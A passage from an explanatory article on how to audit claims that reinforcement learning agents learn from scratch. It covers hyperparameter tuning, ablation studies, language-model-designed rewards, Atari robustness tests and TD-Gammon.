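Choosing the best of many runs also exaggerates the result. Suppose a team trains 50 equally good versions whose scores vary randomly around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The best of the 50 will score about 122 on average. The team can remove this error by training the winner again with new random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and reporting only the new scores. Retraining doesn't remove the knowledge of the task that went into picking the winner.

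### The five games behind DQN's settings

Mnih and colleagues chose all of DQN's hyperparameters by what they call an "informal search" on five games: Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider. A systematic search would have taken too much computing time. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, a later algorithm in the same family, excluding the design of the network. With only three options for each, DQN's 16 hyperparameters allow about 43 million combinations, so people had to judge which few were worth trying.

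The researchers then used the same settings for the other 44 games. DQN reached at least 75% of the human tester's score on four of the five tuning games (all except Seaquest) and on 25 of the other 44. Five games are too few for the difference between these rates to mean much, but the 25 successes are good evidence that the settings suit Atari games in general and not just the five used to choose them.

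Settings tuned for one task may not suit another. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a learning rate that suited DQN in one environment could work badly in another. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with an automatic optimiser.

### When settings and code outweigh the algorithm

An algorithm's results depend partly on how it is implemented and run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) showed that scores for the same algorithm could change greatly with the random seed, network size or code library. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with its predecessor, TRPO, and attributed most of PPO's higher reward to details of its code, such as how it scaled rewards, rather than to its new update rule.

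In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three of them beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. The team had first compared five implementations of DQN with identical hyperparameters and found that they also differed. For example, at the start of a game, one library fills the four-frame stack with copies of a frame, while another fills it with zeros. The libraries also start reducing the share of random actions at different times. When the team repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of one algorithm, they got the opposite result for two of the three outcomes they checked.

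Tuning can change a comparison just as much. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets, trying about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of the pairs they examined, scores varied more between configurations than between random seeds. Error bars that cover only random seeds therefore leave out the larger source of variation. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, scores varied about as little between configurations as between seeds.

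On robotics and navigation tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team can therefore find good settings for its own method before it can reliably compare that method with others. Omi and colleagues found that behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions and often comes near the bottom of published rankings, rose to about the middle once they tuned it. Their agents learned from fixed recordings, so the exact figures may not apply to agents that learn by trial and error.

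Adkins and colleagues propose a way to measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning. They put scores from different environments on a common scale, then calculate

sensitivity = average score with the best settings for each environment − average score with the best single setting for all of them

For example, suppose an algorithm has three possible settings and two environments:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
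|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A researcher who tunes for each environment will use A in the first and B in the second, and report an average of 0.95. One who has to use the same setting in both will choose C and report 0.70. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25, which is the part of the first researcher's score that comes from tuning to each environment.

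Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to several variants of PPO on simulated robots, in more than 4.3 million runs. The variants that scored higher than PPO after tuning were also more sensitive. Some apparent improvements to algorithms may therefore come from giving people more opportunity to fit them to each task.

One response is to build algorithms that need less tuning. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* presents Dreamer, an algorithm intended to learn in new domains without anyone reconfiguring it. Such a system has a stronger claim to learning from scratch, provided the tests include tasks its developers did not use while designing it.

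### Records to request

Someone checking a from-scratch claim needs to know how many configurations the developers tried, including runs they stopped early, and which tasks they used to compare them. The most useful evidence is performance on tasks not used in these comparisons, with every setting fixed in advance. DQN's other 44 games largely meet this standard for hyperparameters. If no such tasks exist, new runs of the winning configuration will at least show how much of its score was luck.

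To claim that their system beats other methods, developers should also give the rival methods a similar tuning budget, name the exact code they ran, and explain how they chose the test tasks. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 datasets from their robotics and navigation collection, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the sets produced a different winner than the full collection did.

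### Letting a language model write the reward

Some researchers are trying to automate these choices. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the design of the reward:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as computer code.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent with each one.
3. The program scores the agents with a measure of success that people have supplied.
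4. The best reward function goes back into the prompt, and the language model writes a new batch.

Park and colleagues tested whether this loop could design other parts of the environment too. They used the language model GPT-4 and a simulated four-legged robot called Anymal, with five rounds of 16 candidates. A score of 1 means that the robot follows its commands perfectly:

| What Eureka designed | Score |
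|---|---|
| Nothing (people designed everything) | 0.973 |
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

Eureka matched the human design when it wrote only the reward, but did far worse when it had to design two parts. In the reward-only case, people had already made the observations, actions, starting states and stopping rules suitable for learning. The score of 0.986 therefore shows that a language model can do the reward designer's job once people have designed the other parts.

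The parts are hard to design together because the best version of one depends on the others. In another experiment, Park and colleagues improved one part at a time, choosing between human-designed and unshaped versions. The search could get stuck at a poor combination that only changing two or more parts together would improve.

### Designing several parts together

Two systems from 2026 address this harder problem. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) describes LIMEN, which designs observations and rewards together. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes one program that turns the simulator's internal state into an observation and another that calculates the reward. LIMEN trains agents on each design using PPO with three random seeds, then scores the design by the share of successful episodes. It stores the designs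 in a grid, sorted by the size of the observation and the complexity of the reward code, to keep a variety of designs. It then asks the language model to improve one of them. Each search tries 30 designs, takes up to seven hours of computing, and costs about $3 to $11 in language model use.

When LIMEN designed both the observations and the reward, its best designs succeeded in 99%, 99% and 85% of episodes on three grid puzzles of increasing difficulty. They succeeded in 45% of episodes on a task where a robot arm follows a moving target, and 48% on one where a four-legged robot recovers from pushes. When LIMEN could change only the reward, success fell to 19% and 1% on the two harder puzzles but rose to 70% on the arm task. When it could change only the observations, the arm never succeeded.

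The language model's existing knowledge wasn't enough by itself. Jaswal and colleagues asked it for 30 independent designs per task, without feedback from training. These averaged 2.1% and 0.8% on the two harder puzzles, and the best of them did far worse than LIMEN's best.

Automatic searches are also subject to survivorship bias. LIMEN's best arm design scored 67% during the search but only 45% when Jaswal and colleagues retrained it with ten new seeds. On the hardest puzzle, they ran the whole search five times. Two searches found designs that scored 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. The main results come from the search that reached 76%. They disclose all of this, which makes their paper unusually easy to audit.

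People still made many of the design choices. They wrote the test of success, chose the actions and PPO's settings, and set rules such as ending an episode if the four-legged robot tilted too far. They also gave the language model a labelled list of simulator variables. For the arm, these included the frequencies and phases of the target's path, which the winning design used to calculate where the target would go next. The prompt also included general advice, such as putting observations on similar scales and rewarding real progress.

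The success test can matter more than the reward the search finds. On the easiest puzzle, the agent had to pick up a pyramid. The winning reward gave 10 for this but also, as printed, 1 for every step the agent faced the pyramid. With the discount factor of 0.99, facing it for 60 steps would be worth about 45, so the agent could get more reward by waiting in front of the pyramid than by picking it up. The trained agents still picked it up in 99% of episodes, and LIMEN kept the design because it selected designs only by success rate.

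*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. The system also chooses the learning algorithm, its hyperparameters, how the agent explores and how long it trains. A language model examines failed runs, proposes an explanation, predicts what a change will do, and tests the prediction. FARL gives many designs short trials and trains selected ones for longer, but it also keeps some weak ones. In a puzzle called DoorKey, keeping only the early leader would have meant discarding a better design. The early leader succeeded about 80% of the time early in training but 5% at the end, while another design started at 8% and later reached almost 100%.

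FARL's search for a way to train a simulated hand shows how much hyperparameters, the settings of the learning algorithm, can matter. The hand had to pick up an object and move it to a target. One design, with 111 numbers in its observation, succeeded in 41% of episodes. FARL predicted that a simpler observation would help and removed seven of the numbers, but the hand then got worse at carrying the object. New hyperparameters raised the success rate of the original 111-number design to 97%. Park and colleagues observe that robotics engineers usually put much more effort into the environment than into hyperparameters. Here, an engineer who had not changed them might have concluded that the observations or reward were poor.

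Eureka and LIMEN never succeeded on the hand task, but they used fewer training steps in their searches, 110 million for Eureka and 55 million for LIMEN, compared with about 408 million for FARL. DoorKey allows a fairer comparison between FARL and Eureka because each used a little over 80 million steps. Without access to the benchmark's human-designed reward, FARL succeeded every time and Eureka never did.

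Jin and colleagues also tested a restricted version of FARL that could change only the observations and reward. It failed on DoorKey and on a simpler door-opening task. LIMEN has the same restriction but solved the simpler task every time, so the restriction can't be the only reason for the failure.

In FARL, people still supply the task description, the documented inputs and actions, the success test, a set of existing learning algorithms and the computing budget. They can also supply milestones. For the hand, these included bringing the palm within 10 centimetres of the object and lifting the object above 4 centimetres. By setting these milestones, a person had already divided the task into stages, which FARL used to find where an attempt failed.

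### Fitting the tasks to the agent

A third system, *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changes the practice tasks themselves. Its agents are built from language models and do things like tidy a simulated house through text commands. The system analyzes an agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and writes a wrapper around the existing environment. The wrapper might hide a mug in a drawer at the start, shorten the room description or block a convenient command. The system then runs new attempts to check that the changed task is challenging but still possible.

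In the reinforcement learning tests, training on the changed tasks raised the success rate on familiar kinds of household task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but the rate on unfamiliar kinds fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate rose from 66.0% to 67.4%.

EnvHarness keeps the original tasks and the human-written programs that check whether the agent succeeded. Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage because success checks written by language models are unreliable, and filtering them takes a lot of resources. In Park and colleagues' terms, the system automates shaping but leaves most of the modelling to people.

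### Discovering the learning rule

All these systems train agents with learning algorithms that people invented. The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies a paper in *Nature*, describes a way to discover the algorithm too. The agents make extra predictions that nobody has given a meaning. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, uses these predictions and the rewards to determine how each agent should change. It starts with random weights, so its first instructions are useless. As many agents learn from it in different environments, a program repeatedly calculates which small change to the meta-network would have made them perform better, then makes that change.

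The team discovered a rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in other collections of games. They then added two of those collections to the discovery process and tested the resulting rule, Disco103, in three further environments, including the dungeon game NetHack. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and they improved as the team added more varied environments. An earlier method, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020), found a rule in toy environments that also worked on Atari games.

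An auditor can't conclude from random starting weights alone that an agent didn't benefit from earlier play of the same game. An agent that uses Disco57 to learn Breakout starts with a random network, but its learning rule was developed using other agents that played Breakout. Only the tests on environments that weren't used to develop the rule show how well it works without this advantage.

People also decided what information the meta-network would receive and how agents would use its output. The search can find only rules that fit this structure, so someone would have to change the structure to get a radically different kind of learning. The search also uses the reward already defined in each environment, so it doesn't help people decide what to reward.

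### Less human work, or work done elsewhere

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the general argument that human design will matter less. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. On this view, hand-written rewards and observations are the latest kind of built-in knowledge, and automatic search will replace them.

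Some of the new results support this. FARL taught a simulated four-legged "Ant" to run 346 metres without access to the benchmark's human-designed reward, but only 281 metres with it. The difference could be luck, since LIMEN's repeated searches varied widely, but the human design was clearly not necessary. Each new task also takes less work than it used to. A LIMEN user has to define success and describe the simulator's variables, which is much easier than repeatedly adjusting a nine-term reward for a walking robot.

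The opposing view is that the human contribution has moved to the training environments people built, the success test that determines which designs survive, and the language model, which learned from code people wrote. LIMEN's rewards typically include credit for progress, bonuses for milestones and penalties for jerky movement. Jaswal and colleagues say that LIMEN "rediscovers" techniques that engineers use, but the language model may just be reproducing them from its training data. The same question arose decades ago about Lenat's AM.

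Both views are partly right, because one is about how much labour each task requires and the other is about where the knowledge comes from. The source matters more for a claim about learning from scratch, and a reward written by a language model is still domain knowledge.

Jaswal and colleagues removed the feedback from training and kept the language model, which showed that the feedback was essential. They didn't try keeping the feedback and replacing the language model with random changes to the code, which could show how much the language model's knowledge contributes. The discovered learning rules come closer to such a test, since the meta-network started with random weights and no language model proposed changes to it. They are the best evidence here that computation can replace a human designer, although the agents still learned in games that people had made.

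## How to measure what the design contributes

Researchers need experiments, not just a list of design choices, to find out which choices mattered. They change a choice and retrain the agent, or test the trained agent in conditions it didn't encounter in training. Different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same choice, so an auditor needs to know what each one measures.

### Removing one choice

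An *ablation* removes or replaces one component and measures the change in performance. Park and colleagues ran ablations on three simulated robots: a hand that turns an object, a humanoid that walks, and the four-legged Anymal, which follows speed commands. In each run they replaced one human-designed part with a plain version that took little or no engineering. They then scored every policy in an environment with no shaping at all:

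| What they replaced | Hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Detailed reward (with a sparse one) | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Designed actions (with raw torques) | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Designed observations (with the simulator's raw state) | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination (with none) | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states (with a single one) | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
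| Varied goals (with a single one) | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

Higher scores are better, which for Anymal means closer to zero.

The humanoid scored nothing with raw observations, even though these contained the simulator's entire state, which was more data than it had before. It no longer had the benefit of the engineers' work in picking out the relevant variables and converting them into a useful form.

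The humanoid's score of 67 with raw torques is weaker evidence for a clever action set than it looks, because the designed actions were also torques, which the engineers had only scaled. The plain version sent the network's output to the motors unscaled, so the forces were probably the wrong size, and multiplying the output by a constant might have fixed this. An ablation measures the gap between the human design and one particular replacement, so a poor replacement makes the human design look more important than it is.

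Removing some design choices raised scores. The hand scored 3.6 times as high when it trained with a single goal, perhaps because this made the task easier. Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improves training in all three tasks, but Anymal scored −45 with it and −43 without it. The table gives one number for each condition and no measure of spread, so this difference and Anymal's small gain from a single starting state could both be due to chance. The drops of more than 2,000 points are much harder to explain by chance.

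Castro tested DQN in a similar way, varying the frame skip, the number of stacked frames, the action set and whether losing a life ended the episode. He trained each version with five random seeds. For the frame skip and the stack, he used Atari-5, five games that other researchers had selected because scores on them predict scores on the full collection. Changing any of the four settings could greatly affect DQN's performance.

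These experiments show that DQN is sensitive to the settings, but not that a person had to choose them. Castro also found that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow could change dramatically depending on which games were used to compare them. An ablation on five games could mislead in the same way, which is one reason Castro recommends looking at each game separately.

Castro's paper is also useful as a checklist. Its tables list 19 options in the emulator and the popular software libraries, with their default values. One option presses the fire button at the start of an episode in games that wait for it. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 do this by default, so the agent doesn't have to discover how to start the game.

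### Replacing a choice with something learned

Replacing a human choice with a learned component is a fairer test of what the choice contributes than removing it. If performance holds up, the choice was convenient but not necessary, whereas a drop means it supplied something the learned component could not.

Hessel and colleagues did this for four of the standard Atari choices. They used A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward, and trained a separate agent on each of 57 games with eight random seeds. Their fully adaptive agent had

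- a second output with which it chose how long to repeat each action, up to six times;
- a discount factor that adjusted itself during training;
- PopArt in place of reward clipping;
- a recurrent network that received the colour screen at full resolution, in place of the shrunken grey frames and the four-frame stack.

The first tests of these components used tiny problems. In a corridor of nine squares, for example, fixed discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. An agent that started with a poor value, 0.95, lowered it during training and did about as well as with the best fixed setting.

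On Atari they took the fully adaptive agent and swapped one component at a time, either for DQN's fixed choice or for no help at all:

| Component | Learned version against DQN's choice | Result with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeats | Almost as good as always repeating four times | Kept pace for 100 million frames, then levelled off |
| Discount factor | Slightly better | Very poor |
| Reward size | Clearly worse than clipping | Very poor |
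| Observations | Better than the standard pipeline | Not tested separately |

Only reward clipping kept a clear advantage, though PopArt did much better on several games, such as Centipede, where agents with clipped rewards got stuck in poor policies.

The two "very poor" results show how misleading a plain ablation can be. The agent needed some discounting but could find a suitable amount by itself, so someone who only removed the discount factor would wrongly conclude that it depended on a human-chosen value. The same difference between needing a setting and needing a human to choose its value explains how DQN can be very sensitive to its frame skip while another agent learns one that works nearly as well.

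The comparison had no obvious bias towards the learned components, because the team had picked the learning rate from three values using an early version of the agent without those components. But people chose the settings for each component, such as the limit of six repeats and the speed at which the discount factor changes. The observation test also changed the network and the picture processing together, so it can't show which change made the difference.

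### Moving the system to a new domain

If a design choice is general, the system should still work on a different kind of task without retuning. Hessel and colleagues trained their fully adaptive agent and a version with all the usual Atari choices on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physical control problems. They did no further tuning and made only the changes needed to run the agents. They removed the convolutional layers, because the observations were no longer images, and made the network output continuous actions.

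The adaptive agent did much better on average, and it was never worse on the ten tasks where the two agents differed most. It also beat the published results of an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although that agent scored higher on a few.

The results on the new tasks, together with those on Atari, are good evidence that the usual choices are specific to Atari. Only clipping gave much advantage on the Atari games, and the choices as a group hurt performance on the new tasks. The test doesn't show which choice was responsible, because it changed them all at once. Clipping can't have distorted the rewards, because every reward in the new tasks was already between 0 and 1. The fixed action repeats, the fixed discount factor and the frame stack are more likely causes.

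A failure in a new domain is harder to interpret. As Hessel and colleagues point out, either the built-in choices don't suit the new tasks or the learning algorithm itself lacks something important.

### Changing the game after training

All the tests so far involve retraining. Another approach is to change a trained agent's game slightly and see whether it can still play.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on Atari games. The software overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves up and down to follow the ball, but in the "lazy enemy" version it stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent's task of hitting the ball is unchanged.

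The researchers tested six deep reinforcement learning algorithms, all trained only on the original games. They chose mostly variations that make a game easier, because an agent that fails on a harder game may simply have met a harder game. They also recruited more than 100 people, who practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. These are some of the average scores, before and after the change:

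| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite: the ice floes stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

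People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the study. IMPALA, an algorithm that used a more complex network, did best among the deep agents but lost more than half its performance on 10 of the games. The agents sometimes improved, as in the shooting game StarGunner, where IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

In Pong, the opponent's height is usually a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents had learned to use the opponent's position, a strategy that stopped working once the opponent stood still. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo but also earns points for punching monkeys. The researchers say agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. When the monkeys were removed, DQN scored almost nothing, even though the way to the baby was now safe. The reward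 contributed a lot to this failure, since the agent had learned to do what the score encouraged.

Judging an agent takes more than one variation of a game, because its score can depend on which variation is used. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on two versions of Freeway with stopped cars. MDQN, a variant of DQN, scored 40 when the cars were stopped at the edge and less than 1 in the other version. IMPALA scored 11 with the cars at the edge and 35 in the other version.

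Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt Atari games to run on graphics processors and be easy to edit. Agents trained with PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games performed worse after most of the edits, including simplifications. They warn that some changes alter the goal or the best policy, which makes before-and-after scores hard to compare. In Kangaroo, for example, removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them.

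A failure on a changed game shows that the agent learned something narrower than its score suggested. It doesn't show that a design choice was responsible, since any learner that always sees the same opponent may come to rely on that opponent. Connecting the failure to the design requires varying the design as well. HackAtari compares two PPO agents on a version of Breakout in which the paddle and ball are red. The score of the agent trained on ordinary pictures fell from 391 to 4. The other agent received simple masks that showed where the objects were and left out colour, which the programmers had decided didn't matter. Its score went from 259 to 256.

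### Comparing with agents that have learned nothing

An agent can score points in some environments without learning anything. Researchers usually allow for this by reporting Atari results on the scale

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of a policy that chooses every action at random.

Measurements of the random score can differ widely. In Bowling, Delfosse and colleagues report 34 points for DQN and 63 for random play in their own set-up. They also list an older measurement of 23 for random play and a human expert score of 161. DQN's normalised score is (34 − 23)/(161 − 23), or 8%, with the older random score, but −30% with the newer one, which means the trained agent did worse than random play. An auditor should therefore run the random policy in the same environment as the agent.

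Random play is also a weak standard, since an agent can beat it in Tennis by doing nothing. Before crediting an agent with a skill, it is worth trying a few simple policies, such as holding one posture or, for each available action, repeating only that action.

Scoring a random policy can reveal help that doesn't depend on learning. If the score rises after a designer shortens the list of actions, the increase comes from the designer's choice. But a random policy ignores its observations and rewards, so this test misses any help that designers put into them. In the version of Breakout where the agent receives only the distance between ball and paddle, a random policy would do just as badly as in the ordinary game.

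### Why the shares don't add up

Ablations don't show what share of a system's performance each design choice contributes, because the losses can add up to more than 100%. Park and colleagues' humanoid lost 31% of its score without the detailed reward, 99% without scaled torques, 100% without designed observations, 91% without early termination and 24% without varied starts, for a total of about 345%.

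The total is too large because the choices depend on each other. Suppose a robot arm can learn to pick up a cup only if its observation includes the cup's position (A) and it gets a reward for moving closer (B). It needs A to locate the cup, and it needs B because it would never pick up the cup by chance. The middle column below gives the arm's scores. The last column is for a walking robot that can learn not to fall from either a penalty for falling (A) or, provided its other rewards are positive, episodes that end when it falls (B).

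| Parts present | Arm: needs both | Walker: needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 100 |
| B only | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Removing either part from the arm destroys its whole performance, so each appears to contribute 100%. Removing either part from the walker changes nothing, so both appear useless, although the robot would fail without them. To detect this, a researcher has to test all four combinations and calculate

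interaction = S(both) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(neither)

where S is the score. This is 100 for the arm and −100 for the walker. It would be zero if the two contributions could simply be added.

One way to make the shares add up is to average what each part contributes when added, over every possible order of adding the parts. For the arm, this gives A and B 50 points each. The total is now correct, but anyone who reads this as "half the result came from the reward" will expect the reward to achieve something by itself, when it achieves nothing.

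This happens in real systems. When Park and colleagues improved the environment one part at a time, the search could get stuck below the best result in several places for each of the three robots. These dead ends differed from each other in at least two design choices, and sometimes in four. A researcher who ran ablations at a dead end would find that no single change improved the result, and might wrongly conclude that the design was the best possible.

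Hessel and colleagues describe such a chain in Atari agents. Changing the action repeats changes the agent's horizon, which changes the total reward it expects and therefore the learning rate it needs. If someone removes action repeats and changes nothing else, part of the drop in performance comes from a badly matched discount factor and learning rate.

Testing every combination of design choices soon takes too many training runs to be practical. With 57 games and eight seeds, one version of Hessel and colleagues' agent took 456 runs. Their options for the four components make 54 combinations, which would need 24,624 runs. Faster simulators such as JAXtari help, since a PPO agent can train there from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. For most systems, though, an auditor will have to test only the pairs of choices most likely to interact, and report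 findings such as "the humanoid did not learn without this" instead of percentages.

### Discounting skill by what went into it

Another approach is to assess the whole system at once. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a benchmark based on Chollet's ideas, puts it as developers being able to "buy" skill. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking account of its *priors* (what it had before training) and its *experience* (what it got during training). Leaving out several weights, the measure averages over many tasks the ratio

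difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

where the difficulty is greater if the system has to cope with situations unlike those it trained on.

This matches the intuition behind an audit. An agent that learns Breakout from a single number, the distance to the ball, has larger priors than one that learns from pixels, so it deserves less credit for the same score. But the formula also penalises experience. If the one-number agent needed 9 units of priors and 1 of experience, and the pixel agent needed 1 and 9, the formula would rate them equally at the same difficulty. A claim about learning from scratch is mainly about priors, so an auditor would want to see priors and experience reported separately.

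The larger problem is that nobody can calculate Chollet's figures for a system like DQN. He defined them using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in data by the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, and no general procedure can find that length. The boundary of the system is also unclear. DQN's frame skip could count as one of the agent's priors or as part of the game. The tuning runs before the published agent might count as priors, experience or neither.

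Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, around an explicit list of priors close to those that people are thought to be born with. It was meant to put people and programs on an equal footing without measuring how much each knows. An auditor can borrow the idea by comparing two agents that have the same observations, actions, rewards and stopping rules, so that any difference in their performance must come from something else.

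*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions what "efficiency" means in this definition of intelligence. One speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. An audit can be done without settling this, since it only traces where a system's skill came from.

### An audit of DQN on Atari

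The table below applies these tests to DQN. Only Castro's experiments changed DQN itself. Hessel and colleagues used a different algorithm, so their results are indirect evidence. Several of the other studies also used different agents. "Atari-specific" means the choice suits Atari games in general but would need rethinking for other tasks.

| Choice | Task-specific or general | Evidence of effect |
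|---|---|---|
| Merging neighbouring frames to remove flicker | Atari-specific | Hessel and colleagues: a recurrent network did better without the standard picture processing, tested as a bundle |
| Grey, shrunken picture | Atari-specific | Part of the same bundle |
| Convolutional network | General for images | Dubey and colleagues: a different agent needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike |
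| Stack of four frames | Atari-specific | Castro: can have a large effect. Hessel and colleagues' recurrent network replaced it without loss |
| Frame skip of 4 | Atari-specific | Castro: can have a large effect. Hessel and colleagues: learned repeats did almost as well |
| Reduced action set | Specific to each game | Castro: can have a large effect. Kanervisto and colleagues: no clear overall difference, mostly with PPO |
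| Reward read from the game's score | Specific to each game | Burda and colleagues: agents with no score still beat random play in at least 70% of 48 games |
| Reward clipping | General method, but the assumption behind it suits Atari | Hessel and colleagues: clearly better than the learned alternative, and raw rewards did very poorly |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | General method, value tuned on Atari | Hessel and colleagues: a learned value did slightly better, and no discounting did very poorly |
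| Ending the episode at a lost life | Specific to games with lives | Castro: can have a large effect |
| Random wait at the start of each game | Atari-specific, because the console is deterministic | No ablation in these studies |
| Other hyperparameters, tuned on five games | Atari-specific values | Mnih and colleagues: DQN reached at least 75% of the human score on 25 of the 44 games not used for tuning |

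## Case: board games learned by self-play

Unlike DQN, a program that learns a board game usually starts with the exact rules. It can also play both sides, so it has an opponent of its own strength and doesn't need records of human games. Since the early 1990s, researchers have described such programs as free of human knowledge, but the programs started with very different kinds of help.

### Earlier claims in backgammon and checkers

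TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, was a neural network that estimated each player's chances in a backgammon position. After every roll of the dice, the program listed the legal moves, used the network to score the position each one led to, and played the best. It did this for both sides, starting from random weights. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the weights w after each move:

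change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × the sum of λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ for k = 1 to t

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α is the learning rate, and ∇Yₖ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the estimate at move k. If the network puts a player's chances at 60% and then at 70% one move later, the rule raises the 60% estimate. It also raises earlier estimates, with the correction multiplied by λ for each move further back. If λ is 0.7, the position three moves further back gets 34% of the correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

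In the first experiments, the network's input was only the number of each player's checkers at each location. Tesauro called these experiments "completely knowledge-free", meaning that the network had no built-in knowledge of how to play well. After 200,000 games against itself, the best of these networks was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had won a computer backgammon championship in 1989. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and used handmade inputs, so self-play had made up for the lack of both.

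Tesauro then added Neurogammon's handmade features, which described expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. With these, TD-Gammon easily surpassed all earlier programs. The first full version lost to top players by about a quarter of a point per game. A later version, with more training and a short search, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The near-champion and the "knowledge-free" network were therefore different systems, and crediting TD-Gammon with both achievements conflates them.

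Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, argued that Tesauro's learning rule also deserved less credit than it got. They describe their experiment more fully in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998). They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero and repeatedly added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger. The two played a few pairs of games, with the same dice for both games in a pair. If the challenger won enough of them, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

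Pollack and Blair attributed much of the learning to the properties of backgammon itself. Even players who move at random will eventually finish a game, and one of them will win. The dice keep producing new positions, so a program can't just repeat the same few games. Luck can also reverse a lead until late in the game, so a weak player sometimes beats a strong one and has some success to learn from. The rules of backgammon thus provide exploration and a usable reward, which designers of other systems have to arrange themselves.

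Even this simple method needed some tuning. Pollack and Blair made the challenger's test harder at two points, which they chose by watching their first run. When they repeated the run ten times with the same timing, only one of the new players was competitive. When they instead based the timing on how often challengers were winning, all ten were competitive.

Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* that the original TD networks did substantially better against Pubeval. He suggested that random changes to the weights had found only a linear approximation to good play, which would miss how one feature of a position affects the value of another. This answers the claim that the learning rule hardly mattered well, but it does not answer the point about backgammon. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver noted in 2000 that several attempts to repeat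 the result in othello, Go and chess had failed. Go has no dice, and *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* describes how the researchers had to make the program choose moves partly at random so that its games would include enough different positions.

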